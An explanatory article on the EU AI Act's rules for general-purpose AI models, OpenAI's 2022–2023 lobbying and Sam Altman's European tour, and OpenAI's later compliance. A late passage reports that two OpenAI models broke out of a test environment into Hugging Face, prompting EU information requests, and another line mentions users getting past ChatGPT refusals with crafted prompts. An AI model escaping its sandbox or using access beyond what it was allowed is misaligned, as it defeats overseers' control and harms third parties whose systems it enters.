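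They had wanted a threshold based mainly on a model's impact on the market. The Act allows the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, to consider other criteria such as the number of users, but computing power remains the default. They also regretted that the Act gave independent researchers no right of access to models and created no system for users and others to report harm. The training data summary is the only disclosure specific to these models that providers must make public, so outsiders may find it hard to judge whether providers are meeting their other obligations.

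The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act called for codes of practice by 2 May to help providers comply, but the Commission did not publish the code until 10 July. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, though not the duties for general-purpose models.

Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as GPT-4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had therefore held this power for only four months, and it is unclear whether it had used it.

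## Sam Altman's European tour and OpenAI's lobbying

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured Europe in May 2023, after the European Parliament's committees had voted on the AI Act but before the full Parliament did. In London on 24 May, he said OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In June, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials over the draft since 2022.

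### Did Altman go to Brussels?

The European stops were part of a world tour. 80 Level's *OpenAI CEO To Go on Global Tour* listed 16 planned cities, including Brussels. The table shows the European meetings for which sources give an exact date.

| Date | Place | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Madrid | Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez |
| 24 May | London | Talk at University College London, remarks to reporters, then dinner with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak |
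| 25 May | Munich | Said he had met Chancellor Olaf Scholz |
| 1 June | Probably Brussels | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen |

Altman had stopped in Lisbon before Madrid, and he also visited Paris and Warsaw in the week of 22 May. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) puts him in Munich on Wednesday 24 May, but he was in London that afternoon, so Thursday is more likely.

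Altman did not go to Brussels that week. On 24 May, Fortune (2023) still expected him to meet EU officials there, but two days later Reuters' *ChatGPT maker’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023) reported, citing two sources, that he had cancelled a scheduled visit. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory later wrote that he had "shuttled between Brussels and various European capitals", which does not match Reuters' account of that week.

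Altman said in London that he had already met EU regulators on the tour to discuss the Act, according to *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023). It is unclear who they were. His meeting with von der Leyen is better documented. The Next Web's *OpenAI CEO teases European HQ ahead of fresh talks with EU* (2023) announced it for 1 June in Brussels, and she then posted a picture of it, according to *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'* (Goyal, 2023). Her post did not name the city, so the evidence that he reached Brussels comes from the advance announcement.

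### The London remarks and the replies

Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act's wording, especially its definition of high-risk systems. The company had previously argued that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said. He added that OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He thought the law was "not inherently flawed", but that its details mattered.

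Altman was blunter with Reuters, saying that the current draft "would be over-regulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back". He suggested changing the definition of general-purpose AI systems.

Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied on Twitter that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", AP reported. He rejected the idea that Europe was holding up generative AI by writing clear rules, and said the EU wanted to help companies prepare for them. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the Act, also spoke of blackmail. She told Reuters that OpenAI's systems were not fit for the European market if the company could not meet "basic data governance, transparency, safety and security requirements". Tudorache did not expect the text to be diluted and invited Altman to put his concerns to the Parliament.

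On 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was "excited to continue to operate here" and "of course" had no plans to leave. Soon afterwards he told POLITICO that the company needed an office in Europe, according to The Next Web.

### A threat or a statement about compliance?

The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) described Altman as "just stating the obvious". A company that cannot obey a market's laws has to leave that market. His wording supports this reading, because he made leaving conditional and repeatedly said OpenAI would try to comply. OpenAI had also set a recent precedent by blocking ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Garante's order.

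The draft gives less support to the idea that OpenAI might be unable to comply. Altman objected mainly to the high-risk category, but the committees had kept foundation models out of it and given them separate duties. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI could leave EU over proposed AI law* (2023) listed those duties the day after his remarks.

Altman's objection fits the Council's text better, and negotiators would also consider that text in the trilogue. He therefore had a reason to worry about the category, even though MEPs had moved away from it.

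Altman's point about technical limits applies to some duties more than others. A developer could honestly doubt that it would reach the undefined "appropriate levels" of interpretability and predictability. But OpenAI could have disclosed more about GPT-4's training data if it had chosen to, and much of the shortfall that Stanford's researchers found in June was in disclosure.

"Blackmail" is therefore too strong a word, but Altman was doing more than explaining how the law works. He called the draft excessive, proposed a change and raised the prospect of leaving, three weeks before the plenary vote and about two years before the Act was likely to apply. Nils Rauer, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, told Reuters that OpenAI was unlikely to give up a market of nearly 500 million people. Altman was probably using a true but incomplete statement to bargain over the details. His quick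 retreat does not show what he intended, since a company that never meant to leave could have made the remark either to explain the law or to bargain.

### The white paper of September 2022

OpenAI had started lobbying well before the tour. Three of its employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, apparently for the first time. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. A Commission source said they did not explain what good regulation would look like.

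OpenAI gave a fuller answer in September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, in a seven-page white paper for Commission and Council officials. TIME obtained documents on OpenAI's contacts with the Commission through freedom of information requests. It published the white paper on 20 June 2023 alongside the article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). The table compares OpenAI's requests with the Parliament's position, using Perrigo's account and the adopted text.

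| OpenAI's request | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Foundation models not high-risk, but subject to their own duties |
| Drop an amendment making AI content high-risk if people could mistake it for authentic human work | Amendment absent; transparency rule for chatbots kept |
| Exempt minor uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | New exemption for systems without a significant effect |
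| Let providers make safety updates quickly, without a lengthy new assessment | No match reported |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said of the dropped amendment, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, said the new exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, and a spokesperson said the company supported the separate category for foundation models.

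The resemblance does not show that the paper caused the changes. OpenAI sent it to the Commission and the Council, but MEPs made the changes in the table. Three months after receiving it, the Council agreed to extend high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, though with an opt-out.

Others wanted the same things for their own reasons. Microsoft and Google had long argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk use. Axel Voss, a German MEP from the centre-right EPP, complained that the rule on AI-generated text would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". Helberger and Diakopoulos had criticised the same idea. An MEP could have dropped the rule after hearing any of them.

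A record of a lawmaker changing the text in response to OpenAI would be better evidence. Such records are hard to get because the public cannot use freedom of information requests to make individual MEPs disclose what lobbyists told them. OpenAI met MEPs several times in early 2023, so it had the opportunity to influence them.

On 16 May 2023, Altman asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. Leufer found it confusing that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted of its safety measures, yet objected when someone proposed making such measures a legal minimum. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can want licences for very powerful future models and still think that GPT-3, the model discussed in OpenAI's paper, did not belong in the high-risk category. But OpenAI cited its voluntary measures, which a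 regulator cannot enforce, as a reason for lighter treatment.

OpenAI continued to present such measures to officials, demonstrating ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission on 31 March 2023, the day the Garante announced its order. The company said it could adjust the system to refuse requests such as instructions for making dangerous substances. Researchers had shown that users could get around such refusals with carefully worded prompts.

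### How much lobbying there was

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* puts OpenAI's lobbying in context. The group campaigns against corporate influence in the EU and classified the lobbyists itself, but its figures come from meetings that politicians and officials reported.

| | MEPs, 2023 to mid-October | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meetings on AI | 277 | 97 |
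| With industry and trade associations | 185 | 84 |
| With civil society | About one in ten | 12 |

MEPs held 225 of their 277 meetings before the June vote. The busiest month was March, when the co-rapporteurs presented their plan for general-purpose AI. OpenAI reportedly had seven meetings with MEPs during the year, four of them in March. Google and Microsoft also had four each that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce had seven. Van Sparrentak recalled that OpenAI presented ChatGPT's capabilities, assured her that it was doing all it could on safety and asked for "flexibility".

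Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have worked, because MEPs then dropped the idea of high-risk requirements for all general-purpose AI. The meeting figures show that companies had far more access than their critics, but they are weaker evidence that the lobbying influenced MEPs. A new proposal attracts the companies it would regulate, and a count of meetings does not show what changed anyone's mind. MEPs also adopted duties for foundation models that the Commission had not proposed.

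European companies were among the strongest opponents of those duties. At the end of June, executives from about 150 businesses, including Siemens and Heineken, signed an open letter against the Parliament's text. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to the new French AI company Mistral, was one of its initiators. The signatories warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and liability risks for companies that develop or use foundation models, and said these would widen Europe's productivity gap with the United States. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a regulatory body of industry experts.

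Tudorache replied that the executives had not read the text and were reacting to "a few aggressive lobbyists", according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. His reply did not address their complaint about cost, and the Stanford researchers had not estimated what compliance would cost a smaller company. France later raised similar objections, and in the autumn it reportedly joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models in the trilogue.

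Altman had become more conciliatory. After meeting Breton in San Francisco in late June, he said he agreed with the EU's approach to AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg, Altman Offer Support for EU Regulation of AI* (2023).

### OpenAI under the finished law

OpenAI stayed in the EU and expanded there. In June 2026 it confirmed plans for an office in Madrid, after its weekly users in Spain grew by more than 40% in a year, according to The Olive Press's *Silicon Valley giant OpenAI targets Madrid for its first office in Spain* (2026).

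OpenAI also signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI. On 11 July 2025, the day after the Commission published the code, it became the second leading AI company, after Mistral, to say it would sign (MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025)). Its commitment depended on the existing version being formally approved, which it later was. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI as a signatory of the whole code, whereas Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

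Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must prove it another way. OpenAI therefore gained some legal certainty by signing. OpenAI complained in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, and it called for simpler compliance, especially for European start-ups.

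*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that OpenAI also joined more than 180 organisations in the summer of 2026 in signing a separate code on marking AI-generated content. OpenAI had already confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

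The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the case may show how far the duties extend before a model is released.

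*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked for more detail, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Three civil society groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up with the Act's stronger measures, from evaluating models to fines and removal from the market.
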